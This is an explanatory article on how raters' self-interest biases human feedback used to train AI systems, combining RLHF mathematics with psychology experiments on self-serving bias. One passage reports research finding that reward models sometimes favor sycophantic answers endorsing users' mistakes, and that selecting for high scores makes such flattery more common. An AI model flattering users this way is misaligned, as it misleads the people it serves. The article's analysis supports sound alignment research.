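# Self-interested bias in human feedback when raters benefit from the AI behavior they judge

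## How a rater's own interest can enter an AI system's training

Self-interested bias in human feedback is the tendency of raters to judge an AI system's behavior more favorably when it benefits them. Developers rely on human judgments for much of the training and supervision of AI systems, so this bias can affect how those systems behave. A rater is anyone whose judgment of a system's behavior helps to train, select or approve it, such as a contractor who compares chatbot answers, a user who clicks a thumbs-up, or an engineer who signs off on a release. Raters have a stake if they personally gain or lose from the behavior they judge; otherwise they are disinterested.

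A rater's most obvious stake in an AI's behavior is money. In *When AI is fairer than humans*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested whether self-interest affects how people judge financial decisions made by an AI or a human. Raters can also have a stake in their own safety. A passenger in a driverless car and a pedestrian in front of it have different reasons to like the car's braking rule. A rater's reputation can be at stake too. Dong and Bocian (2024) found in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* that people hold AI morally responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's, and blaming the AI is convenient for someone who used it to do wrong. Raters may also want to be told they are right. A user who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may want to hear that the friend was at fault, and a developer may want to hear that the company's model is safe.

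Some users are also raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that these choices help train a later model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method for using ratings to train a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps.

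Developers first collect preference data by repeatedly showing raters a prompt with two answers and recording which answer they pick. Comparisons suit this purpose because, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, people can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better, even though they cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score.

The developers then train a reward model on these choices. This is usually a language model whose last layer is changed to output a single score for an answer instead of text. It learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters chose, and it can score millions of answers that no rater will see.

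In the last step, optimization, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting behavior.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks whose results a program can check. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but fits the same formula to the same comparisons, so the problem described below also affects it. Some developers also have an AI model make the comparisons using a list of written principles. The human judgment, and any personal interest in the outcome, then comes mainly from whoever wrote the list.

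The formula that links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by 1 and about 88% if A leads by 2. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 62% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting lead for A is about 0.5.

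### Adding the rater's benefit

Suppose now that raters respond to two things: the quality q of each answer, as a disinterested rater would see it, and a benefit s, the amount by which A serves the rater better than B does. With both on the same scale, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B) + s)))

The reward model receives prompts, answers and choices but not s, so it attributes the choices to the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for a factor like s that affects the rating but is absent from the reward model's input. Its leading example is a rater's identity.

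If B is better than A by 0.5, a disinterested rater chooses A about 38% of the time. A rater who benefits from A (s = +1) chooses it about 62% of the time, and a rater whom A harms by the same amount (s = −1) chooses it about 18% of the time. The reward model's scores depend on the mix of these raters. The table below also shows the result of optimization, using an idealized form from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × score), where β is the strength of the optimization. The last column assumes that A and B were equally likely at the start and that β is 4. All the numbers are illustrative and do not come from an actual training run.

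| Raters | Choices for A | Learned lead of A over B | Share of A after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disinterested | 38% | −0.5 | 12% |
| Half gain, half lose | 40% | −0.4 | 17% |
| All gain | 62% | +0.5 | 88% |

When half the raters gain and half lose, the pooled figure is 40%, close to the disinterested raters' 38%, and B keeps its lead. When all of them gain, the ranking flips and the model learns to give the worse answer most of the time. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only measure the wrong number more precisely. The bias is therefore most worrying when the raters all gain or all lose from the behavior, as a company's staff or the users whom a chatbot flatters might. If the pool contains only gainers and losers, the ranking flips once gainers exceed about 72%. If the remaining raters are disinterested, it flips when just over half are gainers.

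Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same point about the stress that raters may be under while they work, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Independent deviations centered on a stable preference average out as the data grow, but a persistent shift in one direction does not, even if no rater influences another. Their paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for auditing it, without results, but the statistical argument also applies when raters have a stake in the AI behavior they judge.

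Very large opposed stakes obscure differences in quality even when they cancel. With benefits of +5 and −5 in the example above, the pooled figure is 49.7%, so B's advantage almost disappears from the data. Unequal stakes are a greater problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little and the poorer students lose a great deal. Suppose that information about the grant has a benefit of −1 for 80% of raters and +5 for the other 20%. The average benefit is +0.2, yet only about 41% of choices favor the information. Comparisons only weakly reflect strong interests because a rater's chance of choosing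 an answer cannot exceed 100%, however much the rater stands to gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling is harmless under certain conditions. The learned scores rank answers by their average value to raters if hidden context causes deviations that are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, centered on zero, for every answer. A stake in one behavior breaks that condition because it changes the ratings of A but not those of B. In the half-and-half example, the ranking stayed the same only because the gains and losses were equal.

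The last column of the table depends on an idealization, but Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern with real reward models. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's beliefs or conduct beyond what the facts or good judgment support. For each of many prompts in which a user expressed a mistaken view, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer endorsed the mistake more often on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others. The experiment did not vary anyone's stake, but it supports the claim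 that when scores favor a trait, selecting for high scores makes that trait more common, and their mathematics for this step holds for any trait that raters reward.

### Bias, strategy and legitimate preference

A record that a rater chose the answer that benefits the rater is compatible with three quite different explanations.

A rater's own interest can enter training through self-serving bias, a sincere judgment that leans toward the judge's own advantage. Psychologists have studied this bias mostly in judgments of other people. According to *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025), it operates largely outside awareness: people come to like someone whose misconduct benefits them, and then judge that person's character more kindly.

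In strategic misreporting, a rater who thinks B is better knowingly reports A to steer the system. Rawat lists strategic and ideologically motivated raters among the hazards of collecting feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the usual way of pooling comparisons can reward such false reports, though other ways of combining ratings resist them better.

The remaining possibility is that nothing has gone wrong. A student from a poor family can legitimately prefer an answer that mentions the Pell Grant because it helps her. If she was asked "Which answer do you prefer?", choosing that answer is correct.

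Whether self-interest counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted raters for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or hold authority over the system as a sort of "mini-legislature" that represents the public. A rater who stands in for the designers should not consider personal benefit, and neither should one who gives evidence on whether a medical answer is true. If the developer wants to know what a community prefers, however, honest self-interest is part of what the ratings should measure, provided that the raters resemble the community. Raters with authority may also express their own interests, but on Coyne's account they need to be a random or representative selection of the public,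 and the developer probably has to consent to their authority. The college chatbot's customers would not qualify even with that consent, because they are not representative.

Coyne adds that removing everyone with a stake has a drawback, because often only people in the right situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. Raters with a stake therefore tend to be the ones with relevant knowledge. The instructions seldom make clear which role a rater has. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal conviction.

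The wage for rating does not give raters a stake in which answer wins, because they earn it either way. Bonuses for speed or agreement can make ratings less reliable without biasing them toward anyone's benefit. A speed bonus encourages snap judgments, and an agreement bonus encourages raters to guess what others will say. Some ratings may not reflect a stable preference at all, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

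Agreement checks can still bring someone else's interest into the training. Coyne reports that OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Anthropic's researchers did not filter by agreement in their own 2022 project and removed only a few raters whose work was very poor. If the people who write the reference answers favor a behavior they gain from, screening like OpenAI's selects for raters who favor it too, including raters who gain nothing from it.

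### Isolating the effect of a stake

Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary preference data how much of a tilt in ratings comes from the raters' self-interest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that the datasets open to researchers contain prompts, answers and choices, but often no reliable record of who made each choice. Knowing who the raters were would not be enough either. Students from poor families probably know more about college grants than rich students do, so a gap between the two groups' ratings could reflect knowledge as easily as self-interest.

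An experiment can separate them by keeping the behavior fixed and randomizing who benefits. Suppose an AI system divides a bonus 75 to 25 between two strangers, and chance decides whether a participant receives the large share, receives the small share or only looks on. Everyone rates the same division and reads the same reasons for it. Apart from chance differences between the groups, only the stake can explain a difference in their average ratings. Comparison with the onlookers shows whether the winners rate the decision too high, the losers rate it too low, or both. If participants choose between two options instead of rating one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of the stake's effect. For example, if 62% of those who gain from option A choose it and 38% of the onlookers do, the log-odds of the two groups differ by about 1, which is the benefit term in the worked example.

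The first experiment by Lu and colleagues does not meet this standard, because it changed the beneficiary and the fairness of the decision together. Participants typed tongue twisters and learned that their error rate was 23.4%, against 12.1% for another participant. A "decider" then docked both players' bonuses. In one condition the participant lost £0.25 and the more accurate player lost £0.75, which was unfair but favored the participant. In the other condition the amounts were reversed, which was fair but cost the participant more. Unfairness should lower the decider's rating, so a higher rating for the unfair decider would be good evidence of bias. Under this design, equal ratings count as an absence of bias, but some bias could still be present.

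Even a well-controlled experiment measures only how much a rater's stake changes the ratings, not why. To narrow down the motive, the experimenter can tell raters that their answers will change nothing, which removes any reason to misreport strategically. The experimenter can also ask which decision is fairer or more accurate, rather than which one the rater would like, so that personal benefit is no longer a legitimate reason for the answer. If raters understand and believe both instructions and their ratings still favor their own interests, the most likely cause is self-serving bias.

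## Self-serving bias in bargaining, auditing and moral judgment

Psychologists and economists were studying self-serving bias long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. In the experiments below, people judge lawsuits, companies and one another, and no AI system is involved. The results are still relevant to AI training because the researchers controlled who stood to benefit and who worked for whom.

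*Creating Convergence*, a review of the evidence by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), describes an early study by David Messick and Keith Sentis (1979). Participants imagined that one person had earned $25 for seven hours of work and said how much another should get for ten. Their average answer was $35.24 if they were the ten-hour worker and $30.29 if someone else was. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71, and equal pay would be $25. Both rules are defensible, and participants leaned toward the one that paid them better. Most later experiments also use cases with more than one defensible answer.

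### One accident seen from two sides

The best-known experiments use a mock lawsuit. Researchers gave pairs of students the same 27 pages from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. They randomly assigned one student to be the plaintiff and the other to be the defendant. Each student privately guessed how much a judge with the same material had awarded, and said what settlement would be fair. Students earned a small reward if their guess was close to the judge's award, which was $30,560.

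The pair then bargained for up to 30 minutes. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one version, in which the defendant received $10 to bargain with and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. Both players submitted offers every five minutes and paid $5,000 each in legal fees whenever the offers failed to meet. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. Delay cost both players money, so two people with similar expectations of the judge had good reason to settle early.

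The two sides' expectations were often far apart. In the first of these studies, from 1993, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Those gaps are about half the size of the award. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report these figures in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* and add that each side remembered more of the arguments in its own favor.

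In a later experiment with 49 pairs of MBA students, Babcock and colleagues found that partners who failed to settle had predicted more widely different awards. The average gap between partners' predictions was $41,800 in the ten pairs who failed and $6,562 in the 39 who settled. This correlation does not prove that biased predictions cause the failures, since a stubborn person might both predict an extreme award and refuse to compromise.

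In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when people learned their role. Some participants knew their side before they read the case file. Others read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair before learning their side. The second group showed no significant bias in its estimates, as expected, since its members did not yet know which side to favor. They also settled more often, which is more informative because, once they knew their roles, they had the same money at stake as everyone else and could have become more optimistic about their case. Apparently most did not. As Autor explains it, the researchers hypothesized that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Writing the estimate down may also have made participants stick to it, and the design cannot separate the two explanations.

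*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role early again settled less often, and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful. The direction of the result has held up, but its size is uncertain.

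*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports biased views of fairness outside the laboratory, in talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Real negotiators have reasons to say things they do not believe, so this kind of field evidence is weaker evidence of sincerity than a private, paid prediction.

### Valuing a company for a client

Auditors are supposed to protect investors, but the company they audit pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor.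 Years of experience made no difference. The gap is modest, but the study involved no real client, and its consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put the participants on guard.

The second experiment tested whether people could drop a partisan view when asked. The researchers recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same file about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly, then wrote private appraisals that only the experimenter would see. The researchers told them to make these appraisals as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued it $3.6 million higher, at $17.6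 million, and the buyers' agents $4.2 million lower, at $9.8 million.

Some agents earned a flat $9, some earned a commission on their client's result, and some could hope for more business from the client afterward. These differences had no significant effect on the private appraisals. Even agents on a flat fee gave appraisals that favored their clients, although the price didn't affect their pay and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay. It gives stronger evidence that working for one side can bias people who have no financial stake in the outcome.

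In a third experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The private appraisals still differed, averaging $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients skewed their appraisals in the clients' favor by $1.39 million on average, and the other agents did so by $3.52 million, though chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

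These results suggest that contractors who rate AI outputs for a fixed wage might lean toward the answer the developer hopes for if they think of the developer as a client, even when they have no stake in the answer. No experiment in this group tested that directly.

### Judging people whose misconduct pays

People also judge another person's wrongdoing less harshly when they benefit from it. *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2020) reviews experiments on this self-interest bias, including one that Bocian and Wojciszke ran in a university library. A librarian arbitrarily waived the fine for half of a group of students with overdue books. Those students rated her decision as more moral than the students who had to pay did, even though she had broken the library's rules for them.

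The librarian did different things in the two conditions, so some students may simply have approved of mercy. In a laboratory experiment that avoided this problem, participants caught their partner cheating and judged the cheating less immoral if they themselves could win an iPod than if they could not.

Bocian and Wojciszke tested whether this leniency comes from liking the wrongdoer or from the good mood that a windfall brings. The evidence favored liking. Participants who watched a partner cheat felt worse afterward whether or not they profited, which counts against the mood explanation. The researchers also varied whether participants liked the cheater from the start. When participants were kept from forming a favorable attitude toward the cheater, benefiting from the cheating no longer softened their moral judgment. These experiments all involved human wrongdoers, so separate tests are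 needed to find out whether raters are equally lenient toward an AI that benefits them.

The bias can even affect decisions in which the judge has nothing to gain. In *Egocentric Norm Adoption*, Neuber (2021) arranged 372 participants, mostly university students, in pairs around a circle. Each participant divided points between the two members of the next pair and received points allocated by the previous pair, so nobody could affect their own payoff.

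Participants made two decisions, each of which set one idea of fairness against another. The first set equality against efficiency. Participants could give both players 200 points, or choose increasingly unequal splits with a larger total, up to 990 points for one player and 10 for the other. In the second, they divided 1,000 points that one player had won in an estimation task. They could split the points equally or give the winner as many as 975. Before deciding for strangers, participants learned their role in their own pair, and therefore which principle would benefit them if other people followed it.

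Participants favored strangers who held the same role as they did. For example, those who stood to gain from efficiency leaned toward efficiency when they chose for others. Neuber could rule out favoritism toward one person because every participant shared exactly one role with each of the two strangers. Participants who followed the norm that suited their own position would favor one stranger in the first decision and the other in the second, and the data showed this pattern. Participants who described themselves as good at taking other people's perspectives were less biased.

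This complicates the search for disinterested raters. A landlord who rates a chatbot's advice to someone else's tenant gains nothing from that answer, but may have sincerely adopted a view of fairness that suits landlords. Screening out people who profit from a particular answer would not exclude this landlord. Recruiting tenants as well might balance the bias.

### Sincere bias or lying

The best evidence that these judgments are sincere comes from situations where lying gains nothing. In the company-valuation experiments, clients never saw the agents' private appraisals, and the agents could earn money by getting them right. Neuber rewarded participants for correctly guessing other people's choices, and the guesses leaned the same way as the participants' own decisions. The lawsuit experiments also point to sincere bias, because people who learned their role only after reading the file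 bargained more successfully, even though they could still have pretended to have a strong case.

The rewards in some of these studies were small, and an agent who has just praised a company to a client might give up $3 to stay consistent. Larger rewards have not clearly removed the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite a simulated criminal case in which Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered students 100 euros for accurately predicting the ruling, and the students remained as partisan as before. But Bocian and colleagues cite research in which paying for accuracy reduced egocentric errors in other social judgments.

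People can be partly aware of bias in their sincere judgments. When Moore and colleagues asked agents how far their role had biased their private appraisals, the average answer in the second experiment was 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the agents badly underestimated the size of the bias. Buyers' agents thought the role had lowered their appraisals by $0.13 million, while those appraisals averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. Sellers' agents thought they had gone $0.89 million too high, but the actual excess was more than three times that. Agents also misjudged their own accuracy. In the third experiment, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

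Bocian and Wojciszke also tested whether people were aware of the bias by asking them to imagine that the librarian had waived their fine. Imagined benefits produced no sign of the bias that real ones had produced. People who understood the bias should have shown it in their imagined answers, unless they were trying to look principled. The comparison is also weaker than a single randomized experiment because the samples came from different studies. Still, the result suggests that hypothetical questions about benefiting from misconduct can make people look fairer than they are.

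Moore and Loewenstein (2004) argue in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* that good intentions often fail because self-interest works automatically, while professional duty requires slower, deliberate thought. If so, hurried or distracted people should be more prone to bias. The theory rests largely on general research about attention and impulse, including an experiment in which people trying to remember a long number chose cake over fruit salad more often. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realizing it.

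Many people with conflicts of interest know they are misleading others. Moore and Loewenstein themselves mention stock analysts who told investors to buy shares that the analysts were selling, and who wrote openly cynical emails to colleagues. The laboratory evidence shows that people can be biased without lying, but it doesn't measure how much of the bias in real institutions is sincere.

### What reduces the bias

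The 1995 lawsuit experiment suggests reducing bias by having people judge the facts before they learn what they stand to gain. Uri Gneezy and colleagues found support for this approach among financial advisers in *Bribing the Self* (2020). According to Neuber, advisers deceived themselves more about which option was best if they knew about their own incentive before evaluating the options privately. Babcock and colleagues note that the approach is of little use in actual lawsuits, since people know from the start which vehicle they were in. It is sometimes easier to use with raters of AI outputs, because a developer can hide which company's model wrote an answer, or whom a decision would benefit, until the rating is in. This isn't possible when users ask a chatbot about their own quarrels, because they already know which side they are on.

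Babcock and colleagues asked half of their MBA students, who already knew which side they were on, to list that side's weaknesses after reading the case and before predicting the award. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the others. Their legal costs averaged $13,478, against $27,308, and the gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676, against $21,783. The smaller gap is an imprecise estimate because there were so few pairs. With a standard error of $6,091, it is compatible with anything from no bias to a gap of about $17,000.

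Stark and Milyavsky tried a similar prompt on 468 law students, who played the lawyers instead of the parties. They raised all the sums in the case by 50% to allow for inflation and asked separately about the judge's award and a fair settlement. For both experiments, the table gives the plaintiff side's average estimate minus the defendant side's.

| Participants and question | Gap without the prompt | Gap with the prompt |
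|---|---|---|
| MBA students, judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Law students, judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Law students, fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Among the law students, the prompt removed the modest bias in predictions of the award but had almost no effect on judgments of fairness. Listing weaknesses helps people predict an award because the award doesn't depend on their own opinion, whereas a fairness judgment has no such external reference. Some students may also have taken the fairness question as asking what their client deserved. For AI ratings, this suggests that the technique may work better for a question like "Would a panel of doctors call this answer correct?" than for "Which answer is better?"

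The remedy may also weaken when the stakes are real. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study in which prompting practicing lawyers to consider the other side of their actual cases did not reduce their overconfidence. The researchers who ran that study suspected that the lawyers were harder to influence because they were more invested in the result. Choosing better judges is not an easy alternative. Students with a strong need for closure, meaning a desire for definite answers, were more biased, and only the 11% or so with the lowest need for closure avoided significant bias about fairness.

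Babcock and colleagues report that merely telling participants about the bias in the lawsuit experiments changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. In the experiment where participants listed weaknesses, the instructions also warned them about bias, so the improvement came from the two together. Since the warning had failed by itself, the listing probably accounted for most of the improvement.

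In 2025, Lu and colleagues applied education and accountability to judgments of moral character, where they say effective remedies are underexplored. The effect of accountability depends on whom a person must answer to. Research cited by Moore and colleagues found that people shift their judgments toward the known preferences of whoever will hold them accountable, and that auditors who feel accountable to the client issue more favorable reports than those who feel accountable to colleagues in their own firm. A rater who must justify ratings to the developer's product team could therefore become more biased, while one who answers to an independent reviewer might become less so.

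Moore and Loewenstein argue that penalties are a weak deterrent because the reward for slanting a judgment is immediate, while punishment is distant and unlikely. Moderate fines can also make people feel that they may misbehave if they pay for it. When a day care center began fining parents for late pickups, late pickups increased. Moore and Loewenstein would remove conflicts of interest wherever possible, for example by forbidding accountants to sell consulting services to the companies they audit, though whether such reforms work in practice is a separate question.

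Institutions often choose disclosure instead, because it leaves the conflict in place and relies on the audience to allow for it. Cain examines the many shortcomings of this approach. Disclosure could backfire if advisers feel freer to exaggerate after issuing a warning and listeners do not discount the advice enough. Listeners have little basis for deciding how much to discount, since even a candid adviser may not know the size of the bias. Correcting the buyers' agents' appraisals by the agents' own estimates of their bias would have added back $0.13 million of a $4.2 million shortfall. In AI training, developers would also have to build any disclosed stake into the reward model, which would not otherwise receive it.

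## Judging an AI decision that pays the rater

People judge misconduct less harshly when they benefit from it, apparently because they come to like the wrongdoer. They might not be as lenient with an AI, which has no obvious character to like. Miazek and Bocian tested this in three online experiments with 1,880 Americans. Participants judged the fairness and morality of an AI or a human whose financial decision benefited them, harmed them or left them unaffected.

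In the first two experiments, participants rated a decision-maker as fairer and more moral when an unfair decision benefited them rather than others. The third experiment compared an unfair decision that paid the participant with a fair one that cost the participant money. Participants still rated the unfair decision-maker higher, which is good evidence of bias.

The bias also appeared when an AI made the decision, but it was weaker than when a human did. Miazek and Bocian attribute the difference to participants seeing the AI as less able to think and feel, and liking it less. This fits the earlier evidence about human wrongdoers, since a benefit should soften people's judgment less when its provider is hard to like. The ratings fit this account, but other differences between an AI and a human could produce a similar pattern.

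### Personal outcomes against group bias

A rater's own result can affect their judgment of a system more than evidence that it treats other people badly. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, that the site was experimenting with an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification. The qualification gives workers access to tasks that often pay more.

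The workers first read how the algorithm was developed and saw a table of its error rates. One version of the table showed rates close to 6% for every group. The other showed 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with further gaps by age and race. The workers then entered their IDs, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their work history, but the pass or fail result they received was random.

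Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. Workers who passed under the unequal algorithm would therefore rate it about 0.6 points higher, on average, than similar workers who failed under the even-handed algorithm would rate that one. If the two effects add up, the unequal algorithm could match the even-handed one's average rating by passing 38 more of every 100 raters.

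Some of this effect could be reasonable inference. Most of the workers expected to pass, and someone with a good record who fails has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But 153 workers expected to fail, and they too rated the algorithm as fairer if they passed. Passing should have made them doubt the algorithm's accuracy, because it contradicted what they expected.

The experiment is less informative about motive. The workers believed that the site was testing the algorithm, so those who failed may have strategically exaggerated their complaints in the hope of stopping it. The experiment also had no comparison group of onlookers.

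When workers read that the organization published details such as the algorithm's features and accuracy, they penalized unequal error rates more heavily, but their own result still mattered about as much. Who had built the algorithm and whether staff reviewed its decisions did not significantly change the effect of the result. The effect was smallest among people with more than a bachelor's degree, and larger among women than men.

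### Whether people are less biased toward an AI

Wang and colleagues studied only an algorithm. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, compared reactions to AI and human decisions by asking people to imagine a dispute at work. In one experiment, 177 students at an Asian university imagined competing with another intern for credit for a project and a job offer. In another, 421 American adults imagined a similar dispute with a coworker over a bonus. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute, and participants were randomly assigned to win or lose.

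The table shows how much lower the losers' fairness ratings were than the winners', on a seven-point scale. The AI figures follow from the published regression estimates.

| Participants and prize | Human manager | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Students, credit and job offer | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| American adults, bonus | 2.35 | 1.51 |

In the student experiment, the outcome affected ratings of the AI about half as much as ratings of the manager, and in the other experiment about two-thirds as much. Winners rated the AI and the manager about equally, but losers rated the AI higher, by 0.72 points in one experiment and 0.53 in the other. In two further experiments, participants imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. They rated the AI higher if the penalty was dismissal, but not if it was a three-month suspension or if the employee escaped punishment.

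Participants only imagined these outcomes, and imagined benefits produced no sign of bias in Bocian and Wojciszke's library study. But the librarian in that study had plainly broken the rules, while participants in a dispute over credit can easily believe they deserved to win.

In another of Choi and Chao's experiments, the decision had a small real consequence. All 218 students practiced clicking dots on a screen, then learned that an AI or a research assistant had supposedly found their practice round unsatisfactory and required five more. They rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and the analysis linked this difference to seeing the AI as unemotional but not to seeing it as objective. Because every student received bad news, the experiment doesn't measure how much self-interest changed the ratings.

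The AI's advantage may depend on what people know about it. In the last experiment, 1,092 participants imagined being denied a bonus, and some who read about an AI also read that algorithms can learn managers' biases. Choi and Chao conclude that this reminder removed the difference between the AI and the manager, but the coding they describe compares each group with the average of all three groups, not with the manager. Their estimates imply that the AI scored 0.29 points above the manager without the reminder and 0.16 above with it. The reminder may have roughly halved the gap, but the data are too imprecise to establish that it halved or closed it.

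Findings conflict on when people respond differently to decisions by algorithms and humans. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, summarizes ten studies by Yalcin and colleagues (2021) of people's attitudes to a company that had made a decision about them. People viewed the company somewhat more positively if a human had made a favorable decision than if an algorithm had, but their attitudes after an unfavorable decision did not depend on who made it. Choi and Chao found a difference only after bad news. They suggest that people distinguish between humans and algorithms after good news if they hope to gain something new, such as membership of an organization, and after bad news if they could lose something they already have. This would reconcile the results, but none of these studies compared the two situations within one experiment. Both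 sets of results still imply that the outcome matters less when an algorithm decides.

A field experiment at a German university found no such difference. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 students on 39 courses who ranked their preferred topics for presentations or projects. Some lecturers said they would allocate the topics themselves and others said an AI would, but the same conventional matching algorithm made every allocation. Students who considered their topic more favorable also considered the process much fairer, and this relationship was about equally strong whether they had been told that a lecturer or an AI would decide. The Bayes factor for a difference was 0.09, so the data were about 11 times as probable under a model without one. Assuring students that the process was fair had no detectable effect on their ratings.

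The students had a modest but real stake in their topics, which is an advantage over imagined disputes. But they rated how favorable their outcomes were after the allocation, so some may have felt better about a topic because they thought the process was fair. That could inflate the link between favorability and fairness. Esch and colleagues also suggest that the decision-maker might matter more when outcomes are very bad. An unwanted presentation topic is a much smaller setback than dismissal, so their result does not rule out the advantage that Choi and Chao found for AI after severe decisions.

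Bad news from an AI can also seem less fair than bad news from a person. In Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, 250 seventh-grade students in China imagined losing points on mathematics homework and rated the grading as fairer if their teacher, rather than an AI, had done it. Explaining the deduction widened the gap. The students may have trusted their teacher more because they knew the teacher and not the AI. The design is weak because the researchers assigned each of the four conditions to a single class, so any difference between the classes could have affected the results.

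The evidence that people rate decisions as fairer when the outcome favors them is much more consistent than the evidence that this bias is weaker when an AI makes the decision. The first finding matters more for anyone collecting ratings of an AI, because even a weaker bias can change which system gets the highest rating.

### When the rater's group benefits

People can also have a stake in an algorithm through a group they belong to, even before it has made a decision about them. Utz expected women to judge a loan algorithm that favored men more harshly than men did. In her first experiment, 594 people imagined applying for a large loan and saw how often the bank's algorithm granted loans to people who couldn't repay them. In the unbiased version, the rate was about 8% for both sexes. In the version that favored men, it was 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women.

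Participants rated how much the algorithm disadvantaged certain groups, on a scale from 1 to 7. Men and women gave the algorithm that favored men almost the same score, 5.20 and 5.06. They differed over the unbiased algorithm, which women rated 5.00 and men 4.49. A second experiment, with about 400 people and a larger difference in error rates, produced a similar pattern, but the pattern was statistically clear only among participants who understood which group the algorithm favored.

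This does not look like the bias that Utz predicted. Women may have doubted that an algorithm with nearly equal error rates was fair, given how often they have faced discrimination in lending. Utz suggests a subtler form of self-interest, because men recognized the bias in their favor but did not find the algorithm's use much less acceptable. The second experiment weakens this interpretation. Among participants who had understood the figures, men lowered their acceptability ratings by 0.64 points when the algorithm favored men, and women by only 0.26.

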